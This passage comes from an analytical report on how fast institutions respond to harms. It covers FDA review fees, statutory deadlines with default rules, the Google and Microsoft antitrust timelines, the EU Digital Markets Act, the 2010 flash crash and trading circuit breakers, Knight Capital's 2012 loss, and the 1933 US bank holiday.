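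Twice as many volunteers would have cut the 45 days to about 22. A faster-spreading epidemic also shortens this period, and cases surged in the autumn of 2020. Pfizer had planned to first analyze the results after 32 cases, but later agreed with the FDA to wait for 62. By the time it ran the analysis, there were 94. But more volunteers or infections could not shorten the 28 days or the safety follow-up.

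Fast growth would shorten part of this wait. If a new kind of robot injures people immediately, a pattern will emerge sooner when more robots are at work. But growth would not shorten the wait for harms that develop slowly. Chronic silicosis, for example, usually appears ten years or more after a worker first breathes the dust. If the activity causing such a harm doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years, before most cases appeared. To act sooner, regulators would have to rely on animal tests, models or comparisons with similar hazards, and a court may treat those projections as the court did in the asbestos ruling.

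### Paying for faster drug review

The FDA had learned to work faster well before the pandemic. In the 1980s and early 1990s it had too few reviewers for the applications it received, and companies and patients complained about the wait. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay a fee when they apply, and the FDA spends the money on reviewing drugs. In return, the FDA agreed that by 1997 it would decide 90% of standard applications within 12 months, later shortened to ten, and 90% of priority applications within six.

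The median time to approve a new type of drug fell from about 23 months in 1993 to about 12 months by the end of the decade. Review times were already falling before the fees, so the fees don't explain the whole drop. *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018* (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2020) found that the typical review shrank from more than three years in 1983 to less than one in 2017. But the time from the start of human trials to approval, which includes gathering the evidence, stayed at about eight years throughout.

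Fees also help with the overloaded-court problem, in which a fixed staff gets slower as cases pile up. Each new application brings in money to pay its reviewers, without a new decision by Congress. If applications doubled every year, fee income could roughly keep pace, but the FDA would still have to find and train twice as many reviewers each year.

The arrangement makes the FDA depend on the industry it regulates, whose fees now pay most of the salaries of drug reviewers. Its deadlines may also lead to rushed decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched up just before the deadline and that companies later had to withdraw those drugs for safety reasons more often than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data behind the safety finding.

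### Deadlines that enforce themselves

Deadlines seem to have sped up OSHA's work too. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards that GAO examined, and those took an average of 55 months, about half as long as the rest. The comparison overstates the effect of deadlines, because Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some of the normal procedures. In 2000, Congress gave OSHA six months to revise its rules on needle injuries and let the agency skip public comment. OSHA met the deadline, but it had already been working on the subject for two years.

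An agency can miss a deadline if doing so has no consequences. The law gives the Interior Department one year to complete or withdraw many of its proposals to protect endangered species. Yackee and Yackee found that the department finished just under 60% of its endangered species rules in that time, and suggested that it may face few consequences for missing the deadline.

Congress took a stronger approach to hazardous waste. A 1976 law gave the EPA 18 months to write the main rules, but the agency finished about two years late, after others had sued it. So in 1984 Congress wrote the consequences of delay into the law. For each group of wastes, the EPA had to specify by a fixed date how companies must treat the waste before burying it. If the agency missed the date, a default rule, which lawyers call a hammer, banned companies from burying that waste at all.

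The default worked because it changed who gained from delay. Chemical companies that might otherwise have fought a treatment rule for years now needed one, because the alternative was a ban. The EPA issued its rule for solvents and dioxins on 7 November 1986, one day before the ban would have started, and signed the rule for the final group on 8 May 1990, the day of the deadline. For two groups in between, Congress had chosen a milder default that allowed some burial to continue, and the EPA left many of those wastes without a standard until 1990. A court later overturned parts of the 1990 rule.

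Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, proposes using the same device for AI. Congress would create an expert agency by a law that sets specific duties and firm deadlines, with default rules that take effect automatically if the agency misses a deadline, "as Congress did for hazardous waste". She also describes a plan by Senator Mark Kelly that would give federal agencies six months to publish AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. If the economy doubled every year, output would grow 1.4-fold in those six months and 215-fold in the time OSHA takes, on average, to issue a standard.

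A default rule is an automatic trigger whose threshold is a date. It caps the decision lag, but lawmakers have to choose the default before they know how the technology will develop. Kornbluh leaves open what the defaults for AI should be. Developers would want safety standards quickly if the default banned the release of certain models until those standards existed, but they would benefit from stalling if it were only a light reporting duty.

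Deadlines also take up an agency's staff time, and mine safety officials told GAO that meeting theirs sometimes meant setting aside work on other hazards. A legislature can always postpone a deadline, as the European Parliament and the Council did with the fixed starting date for the EU's high-risk AI rules, six days before it was due to arrive.

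## The US search monopoly case against Google

The Sherman Act, which makes it illegal to monopolise a market, dates from 1890, so the US Justice Department needed no new law to challenge Google's hold on internet search. Getting a final court order still took more than five years. Both sides have appealed, and late in the sixth year they were still arguing about how to carry it out.

### From complaint to appeal

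The case concerns contracts under which Google paid Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default on their phones and browsers. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta's remedies ruling of 2 September, gives the dates in the case up to that point.

| Date | Stage | Months since filing |
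|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2020 | The Justice Department and 11 states sue | 0 |
| 12 September 2023 | The trial begins | 35 |
| 5 August 2024 | Mehta rules that Google broke the law | 45 |
| 22 April 2025 | A hearing on remedies begins | 54 |
| 2 September 2025 | Mehta decides on the remedies | 58 |
| 5 December 2025 | Mehta issues the final judgment | 61 |
| 16 January 2026 | Google appeals | 63 |
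| 3 February 2026 | The government appeals too | 63 |

Mehta found that the contracts had shut out rivals for more than a decade. Google's share of US searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89% in 2020. With 2009 as a rough starting point, the government took 11 years to sue, about twice as long as the court then took to decide the case.

Most federal civil cases end in a settlement or dismissal, typically within about a year. Cases that go to trial usually take around three years to get there, so Google's trial began at about the normal time. The two sides spent much of that time collecting evidence, which extra judges would not have sped up, although they would shorten the wait in an overloaded court. The case then took another two years because the court, at the parties' request, decided whether Google had broken the law before hearing evidence on what to do about it.

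The appeal will add at least another year. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) reports that this appeals court usually takes about a year from the notice of appeal. In October 2026 both sides asked for priority, hoping to argue the case as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, was still marked "oral argument not yet scheduled". Whichever side loses the appeal can then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

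The main remedy has been slow to start. Google must share some search data with rivals and supply them with search results. Mehta expected setting up an expert committee and the necessary procedures to take a year. When Google asked him to suspend these duties during the appeal, he refused in May 2026, partly because they were "still months away" and so could not yet be harming Google (MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026)). The licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the list of eligible rivals were unsettled, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google was still objecting to the government's proposed terms in October.

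The lawsuit changed Google's behaviour before the judgment. By the time of the remedies hearing, Google had rewritten some of its contracts to let phone makers choose a different search engine for each device. A few weeks before the hearing, it also told three partners they could install other companies' AI assistants.

### The arrival of chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT two years after the government sued Google and nine months before the trial began, but no witness at the trial described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. When the remedies hearing opened 17 months after the trial ended, the first witness described chatbots as a near-term threat.

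Between the two hearings, investors had put large sums into companies competing with Google. At the trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called internet search the biggest "no fly zone" in Silicon Valley for investors. By spring 2025 OpenAI had raised another $40 billion, and Google estimated that ChatGPT was handling 1.2 billion queries a day. Investors valued Perplexity, which makes an AI search tool, at $1 billion in spring 2024 and $9 billion that December, so its valuation doubled every two to three months on average. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots.

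Google still dominated ordinary search, though. No rival had taken market share from it, and the AI summaries it added above its results had raised the number of US searches by 1.5% to 2%.

The factor 2^(C/D) is therefore a poor measure of the delay's effect in this case. A company with 80% of a market can't double its share, and Google's share was rising slowly. The problem was that competition was moving to a new market after the court had spent years studying the old one.

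### How AI changed the remedies

Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". Judges usually settle disputes about the past, but here the two sides wanted him to predict the future, which he called "not exactly a judge's forte".

Mehta extended the order to AI. The ban on exclusive contracts covers Google's Gemini app as well as its search engine. AI companies can also apply for the search data, and Mehta rewrote the government's definition of a competitor to ensure that firms such as OpenAI would qualify. Google objected that chatbots had not been part of the case. Mehta replied that they answer many of the same questions as search engines, and that Google could otherwise use its dominance in search to win the new market.

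The parties argued again over which AI products the order should cover. The government's wording would have included any product that uses generative AI, even features of Gmail and Google Photos. In a second ruling, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 5 December, Mehta limited the order to products for which answering questions on a wide range of topics is a main function. That definition fits the chatbots of 2025 reasonably well, but by April 2026 he asked whether changing technology would force him to revise the order again, according to the case timeline in Law360's *United States of America et al v. Google LLC*.

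AI also gave Mehta a reason to reject some remedies, most importantly a ban on paying for default placement. Google spent more than $26 billion on these payments in 2021. Mehta accepted that a ban could open up the market, but he thought many phone makers would keep Google as the default anyway, saving Google billions, while others would lose income they depended on. Mozilla feared the loss could end its Firefox browser. These objections did not involve AI, but he added that letting the payments continue was "more palatable" than it would have been after the trial, because AI companies now had the money and technology to compete. He said he would reconsider if competition did not recover.

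Mehta also refused to stop Google from favouring its own products, for example by building Gemini into its Chrome browser. He had not found such conduct illegal at trial, and Google's AI rivals were doing the same with their own products. The government wanted the order to last up to ten years, but Mehta chose six because a longer order might become outdated while AI was advancing "seemingly at light speed".

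Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) credits AI with sparing Google the harshest outcomes. That explanation fits Mehta's refusal to ban payments better than his refusal to order the sale of Chrome. He summarized his reasons for refusing the sale by saying that Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints.

Critics disagree about whether the judge assessed AI correctly. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* stresses that Google is exceptionally well placed to turn its search monopoly into dominance in AI. The Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues almost the opposite, that the remedies help companies build conventional search engines when hardly anyone is likely to try. Both objections concern a forecast about AI that no court would have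 had to make in 2020.

### What the evidence changed

Some of the delay protected Google from claims that failed. Before the trial, Mehta dismissed a group of states' claim that Google had illegally restricted specialised travel, restaurant and shopping sites. After the trial, he also rejected a claim that Google had used an advertising tool to disadvantage Microsoft. If the court had granted what the plaintiffs first asked for, it would have restrained conduct that it later found no grounds to stop.

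The remedies hearing, with nearly 50 witnesses, eliminated more weak arguments. The government wanted the power to force a sale of the Android operating system if milder measures failed, but its own economist agreed that this "seemed to go too far". She also predicted that a payment ban could move 31% of searches to rivals, but conceded under questioning that phone makers might not switch at once. Mehta found the figure too speculative. He also considered a study that estimated that making Microsoft's Bing the default on desktop browsers would cut Google's share sharply but leave many users with a search engine they liked less.

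This care hurt Google's competitors, because Google kept buying default placement throughout. The appeal could still undo the result. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google's central argument is that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". If the appeals court agrees, the order will turn out to have been a mistake, and it would have done more harm if it had started earlier.

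### Microsoft, 1998 to 2002

The earlier monopoly case against Microsoft moved much faster at first. In May 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft for using its Windows monopoly to crush Netscape, whose web browser could have made Windows less important. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson started the trial five months later and allowed each side only 12 witnesses. In June 2000, 25 months after the filing, he ordered Microsoft split in two.

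A year later the appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, but it threw out the break-up because Jackson had not held a hearing on the disputed facts about remedies, had not explained his order properly, and had given secret interviews to reporters. The Justice Department then settled. The final decree came in November 2002, four and a half years after the filing, so the case finished only about seven months faster than Google's. Mehta cited the appeals court's demand for a proper explanation in both of his remedies opinions, which together run to more than 300 pages.

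The appeals court also worried about its own slowness, writing in 2001 that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry", a reference to the time since Microsoft's first disputed conduct. By 2002 AOL had bought Netscape, and more than 90% of web users used Microsoft's browser.

The decree allowed computer makers to promote rival software and required Microsoft to disclose technical information that competitors needed. It also covered server software, which had not been a focus of the trial, because servers had become the newest threat to Windows. Mehta relied on this precedent to include AI in the Google remedies. The decree was meant to last five years because the industry was changing quickly, but parts of it ran until 2011 after Microsoft was slow to produce the technical documents.

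### Orders before the verdict

Courts can act sooner by issuing a preliminary injunction, which stops the disputed conduct until the trial. In US federal courts, the side asking for one has to show that:

- it is likely to win the case
- it would probably suffer irreparable harm without the order
- the balance of hardship is in its favour
- the order would serve the public interest.

Requests for a preliminary injunction often decide merger cases, because two companies are hard to separate once they have combined. Such injunctions are much rarer in monopoly cases, and the Justice Department did not seek one against Google over search. It would have had to show, before it had most of its evidence, that it was likely to win and that leaving decade-old contracts in place for a few more years would do irreparable harm.

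In October 1997 the Justice Department accused Microsoft of breaking an earlier settlement by requiring computer makers to take its browser along with Windows 95. Judge Jackson issued a preliminary injunction within eight weeks. The appeals court overturned it the following June because he had given Microsoft no notice that he was considering one and had probably misread the settlement. Windows 98 went on sale two days later with the browser built in.

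A tight schedule carries less legal risk. The Justice Department brought a second monopoly case against Google, over advertising technology, in a Virginia court known for its speed. The case went to trial 20 months after it was filed in January 2023, compared with 35 months for the search case, and the judge ruled against Google seven months later. But she refused to break up the business. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that US enforcers have failed in all three of their attempts to break up a large technology company.

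The European Commission can order interim measures without going to court first if it has initial evidence of a violation and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. In October 2019, less than four months after opening a case against the chip company Broadcom, it used this power to make the company drop certain exclusivity terms. This was its first such order in an antitrust case in 18 years.

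### Rules that apply before anyone breaks the law

European antitrust cases can take even longer than American ones. The European Commission began investigating whether Google favoured its own shopping service in search results in November 2010 and fined the company in June 2017. Google's last appeal failed in September 2024, almost 14 years after the investigation began.

Partly because of such delays, the EU adopted the Digital Markets Act, which has the Commission designate very large platforms as gatekeepers, based mainly on their number of users and their revenue or market value. Six months after designation, they become subject to a fixed list of duties. The Commission doesn't have to define a market or prove that anyone suffered harm, the questions that take up most of an antitrust trial. Gatekeepers can still present their side and appeal, but they generally have to comply in the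 meantime.

The Commission proposed the law in December 2020, eight weeks after the US government sued Google. Google's duties under it began in March 2024. They include sharing search data with rivals, and Mehta's order imposes a similar duty. The EU wrote the law and put it into force almost two years before the American court issued its final judgment against Google.

Enforcement has also been quicker than in a traditional case. The Commission opened its first investigations on 25 March 2024. On 23 April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising. An investigation into Google's search results, also opened in March 2024, took longer.

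| Process | Duration | Growth at 3% a year | Growth at 30% a year | Growth with yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act, investigation to first fines | 13 months | 1.03-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Digital Markets Act, proposal to first duties | 39 months | 1.10-fold | 2.3-fold | 9.4-fold |
| Microsoft, filing to final decree | 4.5 years | 1.14-fold | 3.3-fold | 23-fold |
| Google search, filing to final judgment | 61.5 months | 1.16-fold | 3.8-fold | 35-fold |
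| Google shopping, investigation to last appeal | 13.8 years | 1.5-fold | 37-fold | About 14,000-fold |

Only the first row, at 13 months, falls within the 17-month limit for correcting a harm that doubles every year. The decision would then have four months to work.

It is less clear whether the European duties work. The US government's own economist testified in 2025 that Europe's attempts to open up search, first with screens that let users choose a search engine and later with compulsory data sharing, had not made much difference. Mehta cited her testimony as a reason to reject Google's proposal for an order lasting only three years. The Act's list of covered services, which lawmakers settled in 2022, includes search engines, browsers and virtual assistants but does not name chatbots.

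## The 2010 flash crash and markets faster than people

Stock and futures markets already move faster than people can decide. Computers place most of the orders, and a price can collapse and recover before anyone has worked out why. These markets show how oversight works when events take seconds and institutions take months, but they don't test the effects of an economy doubling every year, since fast trading is different from fast growth.

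### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures. Their staff reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

Share prices had been falling for much of the day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program that sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

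Trading volume can rise without more people wanting to buy. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program was set to sell about 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, then passed contracts among themselves until volume reached 30,000 a minute, its target would rise to 2,700, although no new buyers had arrived. The program sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many.

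| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell off contracts they had bought earlier, and the E-Mini falls 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's software pauses trading in the E-Mini |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
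| 2:45 to 3:00 | Some shares trade at a penny and others at $100,000 |
| 2:51 | The fund's program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

In the last 15 seconds before the pause, the E-Mini fell about nine times as fast as in the four minutes from 2:41.

The pause came from software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. It checks for chains of stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a certain level. If one sale would trigger others and carry the price outside a preset range, the software briefly stops matching buyers with sellers. During the five seconds, selling pressure eased and buyers returned. The fund's program kept selling for more than five minutes afterwards, while the price rose, so the pause didn't work by stopping the original seller.

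A single recovery can't prove that the pause caused it. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, had an interest in praising its own system when it urged regulators to require similar pauses across markets. But the regulators' staff also concluded that a pause can give people time to reassess and let orderly trading resume.

Shares had no common pause of this kind. Many trading firms had their own pauses, which stopped their computers when prices moved too far so that staff could check for bad data or a catastrophic event. Each firm had good reason to stop, but so many stopped at once that some shares had no real buyers left. Sell orders were then filled at placeholder quotes as low as one cent, which dealers had posted only because they had to quote some price.

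The main indices closed about 3% down. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40.

*The Flash Crash*, a study of the futures exchange's trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. They behaved as they had on the three previous days, quickly selling whatever they bought, but on 6 May there were too few other buyers to absorb what they sold. In a survey that June, over 80% of American retail financial advisers nevertheless said that overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading had been the main contributor to the day's volatility.

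### From five seconds to fourteen years

The same crash led to several responses, at very different speeds.

| Response | Date | Time since the crash | Growth with yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in E-Mini trading | 6 May 2010 | Seconds | None |
| Circuit breakers for single shares approved | 10 June 2010 | 5 weeks | 1.07-fold |
| Official explanation | 30 September 2010 | 21 weeks | 1.3-fold |
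| Price bands, first group of shares | 8 April 2013 | 2 years 11 months | 7.6-fold |
| Price bands, all shares, all day | 24 February 2014 | 3 years 10 months | 14-fold |
| Database of all orders complete | 15 July 2024 | 14 years 2 months | About 19,000-fold |

The exchange had made its decision before the crash, so the pause had no decision lag. Next came circuit breakers, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% within the previous five. The exchanges proposed them and the SEC (2010) approved them under powers it already had, so Congress didn't need to act. They began as a temporary trial covering only the S&P 500 companies, and in September the SEC (2010) extended them to about 1,000.

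Regulators also acted before they fully understood the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the final ones to 30 September, 16 weeks after the circuit breakers. A trading pause doesn't require knowing what started the fall, so it is a useful first response to an unfamiliar problem.

Even the final report did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the Justice Department charged him with pushing down the E-Mini's price, including on 6 May, by placing large orders he never meant to carry out. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but economists dispute how much he contributed to the crash.

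The slowest response was the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in American shares and options. Regulators had been piecing together incompatible records from many markets, which was slow and prone to error. The SEC proposed the database on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, according to the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. It adopted the rule in 2012 but left the competing exchanges to design the system together. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and in July 2024 the exchanges reported that the system was complete.

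The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) gives these later dates and shows that the system was useful before 2024. By September 2021 the system was reliable enough for FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, to retire an older audit trail. In 2016 the SEC expected the system to process 58 billion records a day and cost about $56 million a year. Volumes turned out much higher, and the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million.

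The system is now running, but its future is unsettled. The SEC has let the exchanges remove names, addresses and other personal details, so investigators still rely partly on a request system from the late 1980s. In April 2026 the SEC opened a review of the whole arrangement. In November it proposed to repeal the rule that created the database and to take over the system from 29 exchanges and associations, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

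Under the proposal, Congress rather than the industry would pay for the database, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The public can comment until 25 January 2027. Unlike the FDA's user fees, this budget would grow with the workload only if Congress voted to raise it.

### How price bands work

The price bands, known as limit up-limit down, replaced the circuit breakers for single shares. A central data processor calculates the average price of each share over the past five minutes and sets two limits:

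lower limit = (1 − p) · R  
upper limit = (1 + p) · R.

R is the average price and p is a percentage that is at least 5%, and higher for some shares, especially cheap ones. If R is $50 and p is 5%, nobody can trade the share below $47.50 or above $52.50. According to the SEC, trading pauses for five minutes if the price doesn't move back inside the limits within 15 seconds.

The 15 seconds help to separate news, such as a company's bankruptcy, from mistakes, such as a mistyped order, which disappear quickly. When a price hits a limit, the episode ends within five seconds more than 90% of the time, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (2012) notes that the earlier circuit breakers acted only after a bad trade, and that erroneous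 trades set them off several times.

Because R follows the price, the limits don't go out of date as share prices rise. A threshold fixed at a certain number of robots or amount of computing power would need constant revision in a fast-growing economy. But a moving threshold can miss a steady slide. A share that lost 4% every five minutes would stay within a 5% band and still lose half its value in about 85 minutes. Separate breakers for the whole market compare prices with the previous day's close, so they would catch such a slide if most shares were falling together.

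Software applies the bands, but people choose them. The exchanges propose changes, an advisory committee comments, and the SEC decides. The bands ran as a trial for six years before the SEC made them permanent in April 2019. In that time, the exchanges extended the trial six times and amended the plan fourteen times.

Choosing p involves a trade-off, because wide bands let through trades at absurd prices and narrow bands stop trading when a price should be moving. In 2019 the SEC halved the width of the bands for the first 15 minutes of the day, when most erroneous trades happened. The exchanges' historical data suggested pauses could quadruple, but the exchanges expected traders to adjust their orders to fit the new limits. The SEC accepted that nobody could usefully test this in advance and asked for an analysis afterwards.

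### When triggers go wrong

Many pauses in 2015 resulted from how the system set its first reference price and had little to do with volatility. If nobody traded a share at the opening, the system used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. Suppose a share last sold for $6, and the only offers are one to buy at $5 and one to sell at $15. The midpoint is $10, so a sensible trade at $6 is far outside the limits around that price.

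Nasdaq-listed securities had 4,726 trading pauses between January and August 2015. In 83% of them, nobody traded in the auction that was supposed to restart the market, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Tenth Amendment* (2016), and about a third of those securities paused again within five minutes. The exchanges solved much of the problem by using the previous day's closing price instead, after which pauses fell sharply.

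The bands, which act within seconds, also worked poorly on 24 August 2015, when share prices plunged at the opening. The most heavily traded group of shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange had 29 pauses that day, compared with 19 in the first half of the year. Across the market, some securities reopened at poor prices and quickly paused again. The exchanges did not fix the reopening process until November 2017, 27 months later. If trading had doubled every year, it would have grown almost fivefold in that time.

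A circuit breaker can also fail by not triggering. In 2010 the breakers for the whole American market required a fall of 10%, and prices fell slightly less than that in the flash crash. Those breakers had halted trading only once since their adoption in 1988. The SEC later lowered the first threshold to 7%, a level that prices would have reached 13 times between 1962 and 2012. Prices fell that far four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

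China's market-wide breaker had the opposite problem. It took effect on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer, and followed the CSI 300 index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5% move halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the market closed after about 15 minutes of actual trading.

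The two thresholds were too close together. After the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell knew that another small fall would shut them out until the next day, which gave them a reason to sell immediately. Their selling pushed prices towards the second threshold, a pattern economists call a magnet effect. The thresholds in the United States are much further apart. Trading halts after falls of 7% and 13%, and the market closes for the day only at 20%.

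Chinese regulators suspended the breaker on the evening of 7 January. Prices rose by about 2% the next day, then fell by 5% the following Monday, so the breaker had made the selling worse but was not the only reason for it. The regulators were able to correct their mistake within four trading days because the failure was obvious and switching the breaker off restored the old system. A faulty trigger that paused rarely traded shares, as in the United States, could stay in place for years without much public attention.

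### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A company can also fail to connect a trigger that a rule requires. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have automatic checks that stop orders before they reach an exchange if they are erroneous or exceed the firm's financial limits. The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

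According to the SEC's later order against Knight, the company had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but a technician had missed the last one. The new software reused an old setting that, on the eighth server, still switched on a program Knight had stopped using years before. That program no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. In processing 212 customer orders, Knight's computers made more than four million trades and left the company with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions.

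Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't set them up as alarms and nobody acted on them. Once trading started, employees removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. This switched on the old program there too and increased the damage.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the positions piled up, but the limit was not linked to any system that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second, too fast for an employee watching a screen to enforce the limit, though software could have. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, because the stricter rules adopted after the flash crash let most of the other trades stand.

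The SEC fined Knight $12 million in October 2013, more than 14 months after the loss, in the first penalty under the 2010 rule. By then Knight had needed a $400 million rescue and had merged with another firm. The SEC had written the rule in time, but its monitoring failed to detect the missing check before the loss.

### Price jumps too short for a person

Knight's staff had 45 minutes to make things better or worse. Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, looked for price moves too fast for a person to respond to. They searched American share-price data from January 2006 to February 2011 for moves of at least 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, made up of at least ten consecutive price changes in the same direction.

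Johnson and colleagues found 18,520 such jumps. They noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that she is in trouble. Jumps shorter than roughly that were more frequent, and their sizes followed a different statistical pattern. The researchers attributed this to a shift from a market of people and machines to one in which only machines interact.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, had already offered a different explanation for similar events. They found that most of these events in four of the most volatile months from 2006 to 2010 involved a special type of order that can run through many price levels on one exchange at once. American rules allowed this because they protected only the best price on each exchange. If this explanation is right, one large order can produce ten quick price changes without any chain reaction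 between trading programs.

The total of 18,520 jumps is also less alarming than it sounds. Over five years, it comes to about 14 per trading day across thousands of shares, and 0.8% is a small move. Neither point affects the claim about human reaction time, because nobody can intervene in under a second, whatever the cause. But the cause does affect what a regulator should do. If one type of order is responsible, the SEC can restrict it, while a chain reaction between programs would be harder to prevent by rule.

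### What trading has that most of the economy lacks

Trading is unusually easy to stop because it passes through a few central venues. On 6 May 2010 the E-Mini traded on one exchange, which could halt all trading in it and had complete records of who had traded. American shares traded on many exchanges and private systems, with no common pause, and the single database of trades took 14 years to complete. So even within finance, the response was much slower where trading was spread out.

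Markets also produce a clear number to act on, the price. Everyone can see it, it changes within milliseconds, and a 10% fall in five minutes is suspicious whatever the company makes. Few other harms come with such a number. For example, regulators learn of injuries from warehouse robots weeks later, through reports that are often incomplete, and someone has to decide whether a robot was responsible. An automatic trigger based on those reports would still have most of the recognition lag.

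Finally, exchanges can undo trades by changing records, which is not possible with an injury or a chemical spill. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the flash crash, although traders complained that the 60% cut-off was arbitrary and the process opaque. A false alarm also does little harm in a share market, where a five-minute pause only inconveniences traders. Stopping a steelworks or a hospital's computers for five minutes could do more harm than the problem that set off the alarm.

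Electricity grids share some of these advantages. A grid's frequency drops when demand exceeds supply, and relays then disconnect some customers within seconds to prevent a wider blackout. AI models that run in a few large data centres could also be stopped centrally. A later section covers the shutdown systems that AI companies use. A million robots owned by thousands of companies would be much harder to stop, unless their makers had built in a common shutdown mechanism before selling them.

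## Banking emergencies of 1933, 2008 and 2023

Banks lend out most of their deposits, so even a sound bank can't repay everyone at once. If customers suspect a bank will run out of cash, each is safest withdrawing before the others, and every withdrawal makes the rest more nervous. In 1933, 2008 and 2023 the US government responded to such panics within days or weeks, although officials had known about the underlying weaknesses for much longer.

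### The bank holiday of March 1933

More than 2,000 American banks failed in 1931 alone. The worst panic began in Detroit in February 1933, when Henry Ford refused to help rescue one bank and threatened to withdraw $25 million from another. Michigan's governor closed every bank in the state on 14 February. Awalt was then the acting Comptroller of the Currency, the official who supervises national banks. In *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (1969), he writes that he opposed the closure because he expected it to spread to other states, which it did.

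By 8 March 1933 the public held $1.78 billion more cash than four weeks earlier, a rise of over 30%. The weekly figures in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) imply that this extra cash grew about 20-fold between 15 February and 8 March, doubling roughly every five days. With delay limited to 1.44 doubling times, a government trying to manage the run with repeated adjustments could have tolerated a delay of only about a week.

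By 3 March 1933, President Hoover had a draft order to close the banks. But his attorney general thought the only law he could use, a 1917 act on trading with wartime enemies, gave him very weak authority. Hoover wouldn't sign unless Franklin Roosevelt, who would take office the next day, agreed and promised to call Congress into session. Roosevelt refused to commit himself before then. Officials instead spent the night asking state governors to close their states' banks. They sent a fire engine to wake the governor of Pennsylvania, who hadn't answered his telephone or his door.

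Roosevelt suspended all banking at 1 a.m. on Monday 6 March 1933, 36 hours after taking the oath. He used drafts prepared for Hoover, according to Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933*. Nobody could withdraw money during the suspension, which gave officials time to write a law.

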